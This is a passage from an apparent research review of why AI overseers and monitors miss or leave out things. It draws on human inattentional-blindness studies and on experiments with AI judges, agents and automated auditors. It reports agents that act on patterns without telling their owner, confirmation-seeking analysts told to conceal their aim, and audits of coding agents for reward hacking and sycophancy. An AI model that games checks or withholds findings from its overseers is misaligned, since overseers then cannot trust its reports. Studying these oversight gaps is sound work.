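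Among more broadly trained models, the training objective did not reliably affect universality. Models that learned to match pictures with text, for example, were not significantly more or less universal than those that learned from pictures alone. This fits the multitask argument, although the narrow family may have scored lower than the full set partly because of its training images as well as its tasks.

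Mahner and colleagues found that the unshared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. Human raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared, so someone who inspects a narrow monitor may struggle to say which distinctions it draws.

Narrow training may also shift the internal representations of a monitor that starts as a general model. CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did. Huh and colleagues found that this similarity fell after further training on a standard image-classification task.

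### Learning about something new

An overseer also has to keep up with changes, such as the target model gaining a new tool. Park tested a simple version of this problem by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. Park then trained the seven-task network further on one task's questions about Atlantis, mixed with some of its earlier questions. If the network used one map for every task, learning where Atlantis was through one task should have helped with all seven.

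How widely the network could use the new cities depended on the training task. After training on angles, it could use them in every task to a significant degree, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park calls distance a "divergent" task because networks trained on it alone had represented the cities least like networks trained on other tasks.

Distance also interfered with the other tasks. Training on two tasks that included distance worked less well than training on the better of the two alone, though one would expect it to work at least as well. When Park used a probe fitted on other cities to locate cities in Atlantis, the errors were nearly ten times as large if distance had been among the training tasks. A network that had Atlantis in its original training placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so the mid-ocean location didn't cause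 the errors. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference.

Park doesn't know what makes a task divergent, and the link with unusual single-task representations is a correlation. But the result suggests how a goal could limit what an overseer perceives, even if the overseer's original training was broad. Suppose a company updates a general overseer by training it only on safety questions about a new tool. The overseer might answer those questions well but be unable to use what it learned when someone asks whether the tool helps agents finish their work.

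### From representation to report

Even two overseers with the same representation could report different things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explore this using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it, correlation alone can't settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". One answer is that the meaning depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state. Landau and Keren conclude that similar activity patterns don't establish that two networks represent the same thing, and that researchers also need to study the parts of each network that use those patterns.

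Those parts determine what an overseer reports. Two monitors could encode a suspicious edit the same way while only one reports it. A network may also fail to use what it has encoded. Park cites Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that models that join a language model to a vision network often fail to use information the vision network supplies.

This gap matters because many AI overseers are the same general-purpose model given different instructions. A safety judge and a product judge built this way have had identical training, so their training tasks can't explain any difference between their reports.

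## What people miss when they watch with a task in mind

Two AI judges with the same training may report different things because their instructions differ. Psychologists have long studied how instructions affect people by showing everyone the same recording and asking them to watch for different things. People busy with such a task often fail to report a clearly visible object they did not expect, an effect called inattentional blindness.

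### Counting passes

Simons and Chabris (1999) ran the best-known experiment, in *Gorillas in our midst*. They filmed two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each observer watched one 75-second video and counted one team's passes. Half the observers kept a single total, and half had the harder task of counting bounce passes and aerial passes separately. After about 45 seconds, either a woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the game, staying in view for 5 seconds. Some videos showed everyone filmed together, while others superimposed separate, partly transparent films of the teams and the woman.

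Of the 192 observers in the analysis, 54% noticed the woman. The rate was 67% for the live scenes and 42% for the transparent ones. It was 64% with the easy count and 45% with the hard one, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its purpose.

Comparing observers who watched the same video and did the same kind of count but followed different teams isolates the effect of purpose. In the live gorilla video with the easy count, 42% of those who followed the white team noticed the gorilla, against 83% of those who followed the black team. Each group had only 12 people, but across all the gorilla videos, with 48 people in each group, the rates were 27% and 58%. The gorilla suit was black, like the players one group was tracking and the other was ignoring. The umbrella woman wore pale colors that matched neither team, and the choice of team made little difference to whether observers noticed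 her.

Sanocki and Lee (2022), in *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, attribute this to a task set, a configuration of mental processes that a goal puts in place. To count the white team's passes, a viewer has to track the ball and the white shirts, keep a running total and suppress the black shirts. Suppressing the black shirts also makes a black gorilla harder to notice.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. They had people count how often squares of one color, black or white, bounced off the edges of a display. For most participants, an extra black or white shape then crossed the screen for 5 seconds. When the shape had the color they were tracking, 29% failed to report it, compared with 87% when it had the other color. The goal alone can therefore greatly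 affect what people report.

In studies by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, only 6 of 28 people who pressed a key whenever one team made a pass reported seeing a woman with an umbrella, while people who watched without a task always noticed her. Simons and Chabris review these earlier studies but had no group without a task in their own experiment. Among their observers, noticing the unexpected event correlated only weakly (0.15) with counting errors, so people did not notice more simply because they neglected the count.

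### Missing things that matter

A gorilla has no bearing on the number of passes, so even an ideal summary for counting passes would leave it out. But people also miss things that matter to their work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain view on the dashboard.

Specialists searching for one thing can miss another, even in their own field. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, which look bright. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a dark image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

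Knowing about one surprise does not prepare people for others. In *But Did You See the Gorilla*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel to the basketball video in which viewers who were watching for the gorilla overlooked other unexpected events. In *Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed*, 98 people with varying levels of intoxication watched a video containing three surprises. The most noticeable was the gorilla, which 44% saw. Only 6% saw a player leave, 2% saw a curtain change color, and six people noticed more than one of the three. A safety reviewer who has learned to look for agents that edit their tests may be no better at noticing a different kind of misconduct.

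### Did they fail to see it, or fail to report it?

Someone who reports nothing unusual may have perceived the object and forgotten it, or decided not to mention it. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment by Becklen and Cervone in which the video stopped while the umbrella woman was still on the screen. Only 7% of viewers reported her, although those who missed her could accurately describe the players' positions.

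Reluctance to report is harder to rule out. Nartker and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people in total. In one, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line appeared briefly at one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 64% of these people answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

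Some of the experiments also included people who saw no extra object, which made it possible to separate the ability to detect an object from the willingness to report one. Let H be the share of people who say "yes" when an object is present, and F the share who say "yes" when it is absent. Signal detection theory converts each share to a position z on the normal curve and defines

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

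bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the largest experiment, 71% of people shown an extra moving object reported it, and 7% of those shown none said they had noticed something. These rates give a sensitivity of 2.01, which means people were good at detecting the object, and a bias of 0.45. The positive bias means they leaned toward saying "no".

This caution explains only part of the effect. In the same experiment, people who denied noticing the object as a group identified its color and shape slightly better than chance. Their sensitivities of 0.12 for color and 0.23 for shape correspond to about 52% and 55% correct for someone who favors neither answer. Each person encountered only one surprise, so the results can't show which individuals had perceived something.

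None of this shows that people couldn't have seen the object if told to look for it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* gives the example of a guidewire accidentally left inside a patient, which is obvious when radiologists search for it and easy to miss when they are attending to something else. People questioned after a video ends can report only what they remember, but an overseer who still has the transcript can go back and check.

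### A gorilla in a dataset

People can also miss something when the evidence stays in front of them. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset of 1,786 people, listing each person's body mass index and number of steps on one day. Men and women were in separate files. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

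One group of students had three hypotheses to consider: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps correlated negatively with body mass index for women, and that they correlated positively for men. Their instructions also asked whether they could conclude anything else. The other group received only the question "What do you conclude from the dataset?"

| Group | Found the gorilla | Missed it | Share who found it |
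|---|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| No hypotheses | 9 | 5 | 64% |

Yanai and Lercher reported that students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.8, which compares odds of 9 to 5 with odds of 5 to 14. The share of students who found it was about two and a half times as high in the group without hypotheses. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.034, and the two-sided value is 0.040.

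The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalyzed the counts in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They found that the data were about 6 times as likely if hypotheses made students miss the gorilla as if hypotheses had no effect, but only 3 times as likely if the effect could have gone in either direction. They considered the idea plausible but the evidence modest.

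The experiment also changed more than the students' goal. Those with hypotheses had three extra questions to answer, none of which required a plot, so they may have had less time or patience for exploring. But most of them missed the gorilla even though their instructions invited other conclusions, so adding "anything else?" to the end of an overseer's checklist probably won't work as well as asking an open question on its own.

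### The dispute over the gorilla

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that someone who misses an irrelevant gorilla has not missed a discovery. A meteorologist, for example, loses nothing by failing to notice that a cloud looks like a gorilla. Everyone recognizes a gorilla as soon as it appears in a plot, but recognizing a scientific finding usually takes some theory about what the data mean.

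Felin and colleagues also argued that nobody looks at data without some question or expectation. Even an exploratory analysis involves choosing what to measure and which tools to use, and these choices affect the findings. Any scene contains indefinitely many things that a viewer could mention, so an experimenter who picks one, distracts people from it and then calls them blind is doing something close to a magician's trick. Felin and colleagues expected that people would find the gorilla if asked to look for something unusual. In *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) had made a related argument about research on rationality, that a scientist who says an observer's perception falls short has to assume a complete view of what there was to perceive.

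In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that the gorilla was only a way to record whether students had plotted the data. The shape of a plot matters to scientists because it can reveal clusters, outliers and misleading trends. Yanai and Lercher had set out to test whether hypotheses are a distraction, so the distraction was not a flaw in the design. They also accused their critics of using the word "hypothesis" too broadly, for any expectation. Scientists normally use it for an idea they set out to test, and someone can explore data with plenty of background knowledge but no such idea.

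The reply successfully defends the design, since a student who skips the plot could miss something relevant as easily as they could miss a gorilla. But the critics' claim that every search has some direction is also plausible. It implies that telling an overseer to report anything notable doesn't produce a neutral summary, because the overseer still has to decide what is notable. A test that counts what an overseer missed likewise depends on somebody's list of what the overseer should have found.

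### Same question, opposite answers

People can disagree about the same evidence for reasons other than their goals. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, asked 171 computer science students what correlation they expected between wealth and happiness. They then showed all the students the same plot of invented data and asked whether it suggested that wealth leads to happiness. In the plot, wealthier people were happier within each age group but less happy overall.

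Of the 119 students who had expected a positive correlation, 42 (35%) answered yes, compared with 7 (13%) of the 52 who had expected a negative one. Yanai and Lercher did not assign these expectations, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, and some students may have answered from their beliefs rather than from the plot. Still, this result differs from missing the gorilla, which is only an omission, because these students gave contradictory answers to the same question.

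Experts with the same goal can also contradict each other. Yanai and Lercher cite a study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams used the same procedure, and some reported statistically significant effects that contradicted each other.

### Which details people leave out when they plan

A theory called value-guided construal predicts which details people will ignore. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define a construal as the subset of a situation's elements that a person takes into account when making a plan. Its value is

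VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where c is the construal and π_c is the best plan for the simplified situation. U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real situation, and C(c) is the number of elements in the construal. This resembles the trade-off between distortion and rate, with a count of elements in place of bits.

For example, suppose a person loses 1 point for each step through a maze. Obstacle A blocks the direct route to the goal, so the shortest open route takes 12 steps. Obstacle B is in a far corner. Someone who ignores A will plan a route through it and get stuck.

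| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Gets stuck | Very low |
| A only | Arrives in 12 steps | −12 − 1 = −13 |
| B only | Gets stuck | Very low |
| A and B | Arrives in 12 steps | −12 − 2 = −14 |

The best construal contains A and leaves out B, but the reverse might be best if the goal were behind B.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes of this kind on a computer screen. In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. Ratings rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each increase of one standard deviation in the predicted probability that an obstacle would be included.

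Another experiment tested memory directly. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been there. Some of the real obstacles were far from the best route but still important for planning it. The theory predicted how accurately people remembered an obstacle and how confident they were, even after the researchers accounted for distance from the route and other alternative explanations.

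Some obstacles might be easier to remember regardless of the task, so Ho and colleagues tested two more groups. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time as the planners but did an unrelated task, so comparing it with the planners comes close to isolating the effect of purpose. The other followed a marked trail along an earlier participant's path, without having to plan. These groups' answers could not fully explain what the planners remembered. Ho and colleagues did not run the more direct test of keeping a set of obstacles fixed and moving only the goal.

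In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles that were important according to the theory, and they spent longer on them. So a person's purpose can affect what they inspect as well as what they remember.

Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good construal. Their calculation compares every subset of obstacles. Seven obstacles have only 128 subsets, but a long transcript has too many events for this to be practical. An overseer who ignores an important event may also never find out, whereas someone in a maze soon bumps into an important obstacle they ignored.

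### Inferring what somebody ignored

If people leave things out in predictable ways, an observer might be able to work backward from their actions to what they ignored. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, developed a method for doing this. They add to Ho and colleagues' theory a set of biases, λ, toward noticing or ignoring certain kinds of objects. The probability of a person's actions is then

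P(actions | λ) = Σ P(actions | c) P(c | λ), summed over the possible construals c,

and the method looks for the biases that make the observed actions most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple game. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a parked car lost 100 and hitting a traffic cone lost 10. Ice had no penalty itself but could make the car slip sideways into something else. From 125 short drives per driver, the method accurately estimated how much each driver tended to ignore ice and cones. It was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting one lost so many points that even drivers biased toward ignoring parked cars usually attended to them, so their behavior revealed little about the bias.

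The usual alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer what drivers want by assuming they take everything into account. When Banerjee and colleagues applied it to a driver who ignored ice, it could explain the driving only by adding a reward for crossing ice. The resulting model drove more erratically than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Their own method also worked in ten scenes based on real traffic, where it estimated the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

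All of these drivers were simulated, and Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on people to future work. They also assume that the observer already knows what the driver wants, which would be a serious limitation in oversight. A reviewer who approves a session in which an agent edited its tests may have overlooked the edit, or seen it and considered it acceptable. We can't tell which from the approval alone, but we probably could by showing the reviewer the edit and asking about it.

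## What AI overseers report under different instructions

A human reviewer who learns about an edit they overlooked can't review the session again without that knowledge, but an AI overseer can do so in a new conversation. Researchers can give one network the same material in two separate conversations and change only the instructions. Its training and ability stay fixed, so any systematic difference between the two reports comes from the instructions.

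Like any summary, an AI overseer's report can omit something because the overseer didn't look, didn't perceive it, or perceived it but didn't report it. For a network, failing to perceive something can mean that its internal activity doesn't encode it.

### Dangerous findings outside the task

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short text descriptions of radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. The models received each case under three instructions: to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, to report the nodule and mention nothing else, and to report all clinically significant findings.

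The inattentional gap for a case is

gap = R(open) − R(task),

where R is 1 if the response mentions the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. Shin estimates the gap only from cases where R(open) = 1, so a model that can't recognize a finding at all doesn't count as having left it out. The name refers to inattentional blindness in people.

In a second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images. The models were asked either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial.

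| Model | Mentions danger, nodule work-up | Mentions danger, open request | Mentions star, counting ribs | Mentions star, open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

When told to mention only the nodule, none of the four models ever mentioned the dangerous finding. That result measures obedience, since a model that had recognized the danger would give the same response. The work-up instruction is a better test because it doesn't forbid anything. The open request about the images went to the other extreme and came close to asking the models to report the star.

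Shin compared models' responses to different instructions, which shows what the models left out but not whether they had perceived it. Shin argues that it doesn't matter if the models were only following instructions, because people who missed the gorilla in the basketball video also did so because of their instructions. But the experimenters in that study questioned viewers afterwards, and nearly half still didn't report the gorilla.

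The size of the effect is also uncertain. The AI judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they may have missed dangers mentioned later. Shin repeated the nodule work-ups three weeks later and had the judges read the full text. This time, the two OpenAI models mentioned the danger in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate. Even so, in 69% to 75% of cases they completed the work-up without mentioning the danger, and a test that scored only the work-up would have passed those responses.

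Narrow instructions were less effective at stopping models from reporting conspicuous dangers. In 36 driving scenarios with hazards such as a child entering the road, Shin asked the models only for the status of the vehicle ahead, but they still reported the hazard 58% to 97% of the time.

### Room to report, and a reason to

Shin also varied the number of questions in the instructions. With one question about the nodule, responses averaged 189 characters, and mentions of the danger almost disappeared. With three questions, responses averaged 1,046 characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 then mentioned the danger in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never did. As in the earlier example of the safety overseer with a spare bit, more space helps only if the writer has a reason to use it, and describing a nodule doesn't provide one.

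Training seems to give some models a reason to mention a danger they weren't asked about. In a smaller test on 24 of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the danger in at most 9% of its narrow reports. GPT-5 never mentioned it, although many of its responses were empty and only nine work-up cases were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the instructions said that mentioning any other finding would count as failing the task. One of its reports began with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

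Overseers with the same instructions and evidence can therefore leave very different amounts out of their reports. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models, but only the developers can check this.

A second reader closed the gap. GPT-4o mini had mentioned the danger in none of the 24 cases. Shin gave each of its reports, together with the original case, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical omission. It flagged the danger every time. On 24 similar cases with no danger to find, it raised three false alerts, mostly about how the report had described the nodule. The second reader could recover the danger only because it had the original case as well as the first reader's report. (A later section covers audits that have no named target.)

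### Why a follow-up question can mislead

When an AI overseer is asked about something missing from its report, a "yes" may be weak evidence that it perceived the item. Raymond, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Looked but didn’t see*, inserted a gorilla into lung scans and showed them to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. According to a summary in *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model mentioned the gorilla in only 1 of 24 runs while searching five cases for nodules. Models from the same family named it every time when they reviewed the slice on its own. But when asked leading questions after the search, models reported a gorilla almost as often for control videos without one as for videos with one.

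A specialist medical model that outlines objects in scans did even worse, marking a gorilla on 82% of frames from videos with no gorilla. Raymond and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether a model saw something without also measuring its false alarms on matched material.

Shin ran such a control with chest images that had no star or disc. No model claimed to see an artificial object when counting ribs. Under the open request, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36% for GPT-4o. The models reported objects that were present often enough to give sensitivities between 1.38 and 2.32 on the scale used earlier for human observers, so they were detecting the objects and not just agreeing that something was there.

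### What the network encodes but does not say

Researchers can also look for the missing information inside the network. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied three vision-language models that had to give one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a gray rubber cube. Linear probes, like those Park used to find cities on a map, could recover almost everything about the scene from the networks' internal activity, including the colors, shapes and materials of objects the question was not about. Only the position of the queried object was hard to recover.

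Most of this information was lost just before the model answered. A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. The scores for "yes" and "no" held mainly information that affected the answer, such as how much visual noise the researchers had added to the picture. When the probes were given the scores of more words, they again recovered facts the question didn't mention, such as a sphere's material when the question mentioned only its color.

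In these simple tests, the models encoded the rest of the scene but did not report it. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single relevant variable to compress toward, because it must be ready for questions nobody has asked yet. This is one reason a narrow instruction might remove less from a network's representation than narrow training does. However, the three models were small (7 to 11 billion parameters), and a successful probe shows only that information is present, which the model may be unable to use.

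Instructions have some effect on encoding. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted, from the part of a network's activity representing one object, whether the question referred to that object. When the question came before the picture, the probe's accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and was highest in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the text only described the objects or when there was no text. The question therefore marked the representations of the objects it referred to, but this doesn't show that it removed any information about the others.

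### Patterns an agent passes while doing another job

Each scan or picture discussed so far gave the model everything it needed in a single input. An overseer of a long session often has to connect observations that mean little on their own. Rahman and colleagues tested this with agents that controlled a simulated home robot. These agents had a problem similar to an overseer's, because anything unusual in the house was outside their assigned work.

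In each episode, the robot carried out 24 requests, such as finding the owner's keys, in a six-room house. Rahman and colleagues planted several patterns without mentioning them. One was a shortcut, such as an arrow on the floor that usually pointed to the room with the item, and another was a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading toward a power strip. They also included belongings that revealed one of the owner's interests, such as Harry Potter, and a decoy that changed at random. Matched episodes had the same house and requests but not the patterns.

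Three of the four agents went straight to the right room 14 to 26 percentage points more often when the shortcut worked, but none of those three told the owner about the shortcut. The owner received only one hazard warning in the 60 episodes with the patterns on.

The agents had many chances to see the hazard, which was in view during 51% to 81% of requests. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways a person can see something and still not respond to it: forgetting it, lacking confidence in it, or failing to notice it. Forgetting explains little here. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon later recognized more than 80% of the real patterns on a checklist, although their handoff notes to a colleague had mentioned only 2% and 22%. Giving agents more memory also barely changed what they noticed while working. However, recognition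 is limited evidence, because a checklist supplies a connection the agent may not have made itself.

When they had no other job, all four models could see that the hazard was growing, and they said so in every test after seeing three views of it in time order. But these tests differed from the episodes in more than the task. The models saw the three views together, from one fixed camera, with a question about whether the owner should know anything. During an episode, the agent saw the hazard from varying angles among many other images.

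Another comparison comes much closer to changing only the instructions. Rahman and colleagues reran the episodes with one sentence added to the first request, asking the agent to tell the owner about any pattern or anything unusual. The table gives the share of episodes before and after this change.

| Agent | Told owner about shortcut | Warned owner about hazard | Claimed a pattern that wasn't there |
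|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 47% | 0% → 13% | 27% → 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% → 93% | 0% → 33% | 67% → 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% → 60% | 7% → 0% | 33% → 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% → 0% | 0% → 14% | 60% → 71% |

Each percentage comes from about 15 episodes, so the drop from 7% to 0% is a difference of one warning. The added sentence led three agents to make many more true reports and all four to make more false ones. Hazard warnings stayed rare even though the owner now asked for them.

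The shortcut looks like a failure to report, since the agents acted on something they didn't mention. But Rahman and colleagues caution that an agent may follow a visible arrow without learning that it predicts anything. The hazard is harder to classify because the agents probably encoded the separate sightings of the puddle but may never have connected them, in which case they had no growing hazard to report.

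Rahman and colleagues also divided the work among three robots that reported to a coordinating model with no camera, but this didn't help. The researchers found no hazard warnings in the robots' messages they could read, and none reached the owner. A company that splits a long transcript among several AI overseers could have the same problem, because each would see only part of a developing pattern.

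### One dataset, many conclusions

Even an overseer with all the relevant information has to decide how to analyze it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand (the exact quantity to estimate). The analysts chose their own methods and said whether the data supported the hypothesis. Separate tests covered three questions: whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

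Bertran and colleagues used four language models and five personas that differed only in their prompts. The neutral analyst's prompt gave standard instructions. The Negative prompt described an analyst who suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the Positive prompt described one who was convinced that it was true. The other two prompts, CS and Strong CS (for "confirmation seeking"), instructed the model to find the strongest case for the hypothesis.

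Negative and Positive analysts differed only modestly in how often they found support, and on the soccer and programming questions their p-values were mostly indistinguishable from those of neutral analysts. Strong CS analysts found support far more often than Negative ones, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question.

Expectations had only a weak effect on the AI analysts, whereas students read the same plot of wealth and happiness differently depending on what they expected. The students held their own beliefs, and an AI analyst may not treat an assigned suspicion as a belief. But Bertran and colleagues note that earlier studies of human research teams also found only weak links between prior beliefs and results.

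The larger gap reflects more than a difference in goals, because the CS prompt also specified methods. Analysts had to search exhaustively through possible analyses, use one-sided tests and present the most supportive defensible result as their main one. The Strong CS prompt also required them to reach this result by whatever means and keep the purpose of the exercise out of their report. Someone who only hoped for a particular answer might behave more like the Positive analyst.

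The personas also fail in different ways. An ordinary analyst follows one reasonable path through the data and never tries the alternatives, while a confirmation-seeking (CS) analyst tries many and leaves out the unfavorable ones. A reader can't tell the difference from the final number, but a reviewer with the full record of the analysis sometimes can. Bertran and colleagues had another AI model check each record for methodological faults. That model rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by Negative, neutral and Positive analysts, compared with 53% of those by CS analysts and 57% of those by Strong CS analysts. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

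Different models with the same persona often reached different verdicts on the soccer and programming questions, so much of the disagreement had nothing to do with personas. On the television question, even analyses that passed the check disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Since they were all estimating the same quantity from the same data, these conclusions contradict each other.

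More detailed instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team that had studied the soccer data and let them depart from it when they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's result.

### Auditors that change the behavior they measure

In the studies above, the overseer's instructions did not change the evidence it saw, except for the robot agents, which chose their own routes. Some AI overseers create their own evidence. Petri, an automated auditing tool, uses three models. The auditor invents a situation, plays the user, and simulates the environment, including the results of any commands. The target responds as if it were doing real work. The judge then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behavior under study appeared, here on a scale from 1 to 10.

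Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how the auditor's materials affect these scores. Their audits covered three behaviors of coding agents: reward hacking (making a project's checks report success without doing the work), sycophancy (endorsing a faulty code change), and harmful compliance (carrying out a harmful request that looked like an ordinary task). For each behavior, the auditor had the same stated goal in every condition, along with either nothing else, a real codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark. The table shows the average reward-hacking score from about 20 audits in each condition, as rated by three judges.

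| Auditor and target model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Transcripts raised the score in every pair. The codebase lowered it in both pairs with Grok as auditor, while the other two pairs were already near the bottom of the scale.

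The transcripts seem to have contributed little. They came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which describes coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating and gives examples of how agents cheat. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, most of the increase in scores remained. The auditors apparently learned more about how to build a tempting situation than about the particular target. In a further test with another team's description of reward hacking, transcripts had no effect on the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs.

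The other two behaviors showed no consistent effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, for example, the codebase lowered the average sycophancy score for DeepSeek from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised the score for Grok from 3.4 to 5.0. For harmful compliance, GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked so many audits that only the two pairs with Grok as auditor could be compared.

The auditor's materials changed what the target model did, so the judges read different transcripts, and these scores don't measure how much an overseer noticed in a fixed record. When a target cheated readily under one auditor but got a low score under another, the second auditor had never created the conditions in which the cheating would appear. A high score shows how a target behaves under strong temptation, not how often it cheats in ordinary use.

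Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase. It may have limited the auditor to a situation that gave the target little reason to cheat, or the added realism may itself have made the target cheat less. The judges' ratings of realism rose by 1.2 and 1.5 points in the two pairs where the codebase clearly lowered reward hacking, which fits the second explanation. But this support is weak because the judges barely agreed about realism.

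The three judges agreed better about behavior. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.63 for harmful compliance to 0.75 for sycophancy. The remaining disagreement can't come from different goals or evidence, because all three read the same transcripts with the same instructions. The rubric also mattered. When Slater and colleagues rescored the audits from their further test with the other team's yes-or-no rubric, the effect of the codebases was no longer statistically significant.

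The choice of auditor also affected the scores. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did. That difference is almost as large as the codebase's biggest effect, even though both auditors had the same goal.

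## Why attribution methods disagree about the same prediction

Two AI auditors with the same goal can score a target model differently because each invents its own tests. Attribution methods avoid that complication because each is a fixed calculation of how much every feature of an input contributed to a prediction. Their scores still often differ when an analyst applies several of them to the same network and input, largely because each method has a built-in standard for which errors matter, and the analyst may never have chosen that standard.

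### How often it happens and how people settle it

Neely and colleagues showed in 2021 that several attribution methods rank the same features differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem and studied how practitioners deal with it. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

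Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare raw scores, because different methods use different scales. They compared the top five to ten features instead. They said two methods disagreed if they listed different features, ordered them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy pushed a model toward denying a loan, and another in which it pushed the model away from denying it.

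Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features on both top-k lists) / k.

Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The remaining two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

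They then compared six methods on several models. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For an image classifier, two methods that scored regions of a picture had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two others that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. Scoring regions instead of pixels may explain part of that gap, but the methods also differed in other ways.

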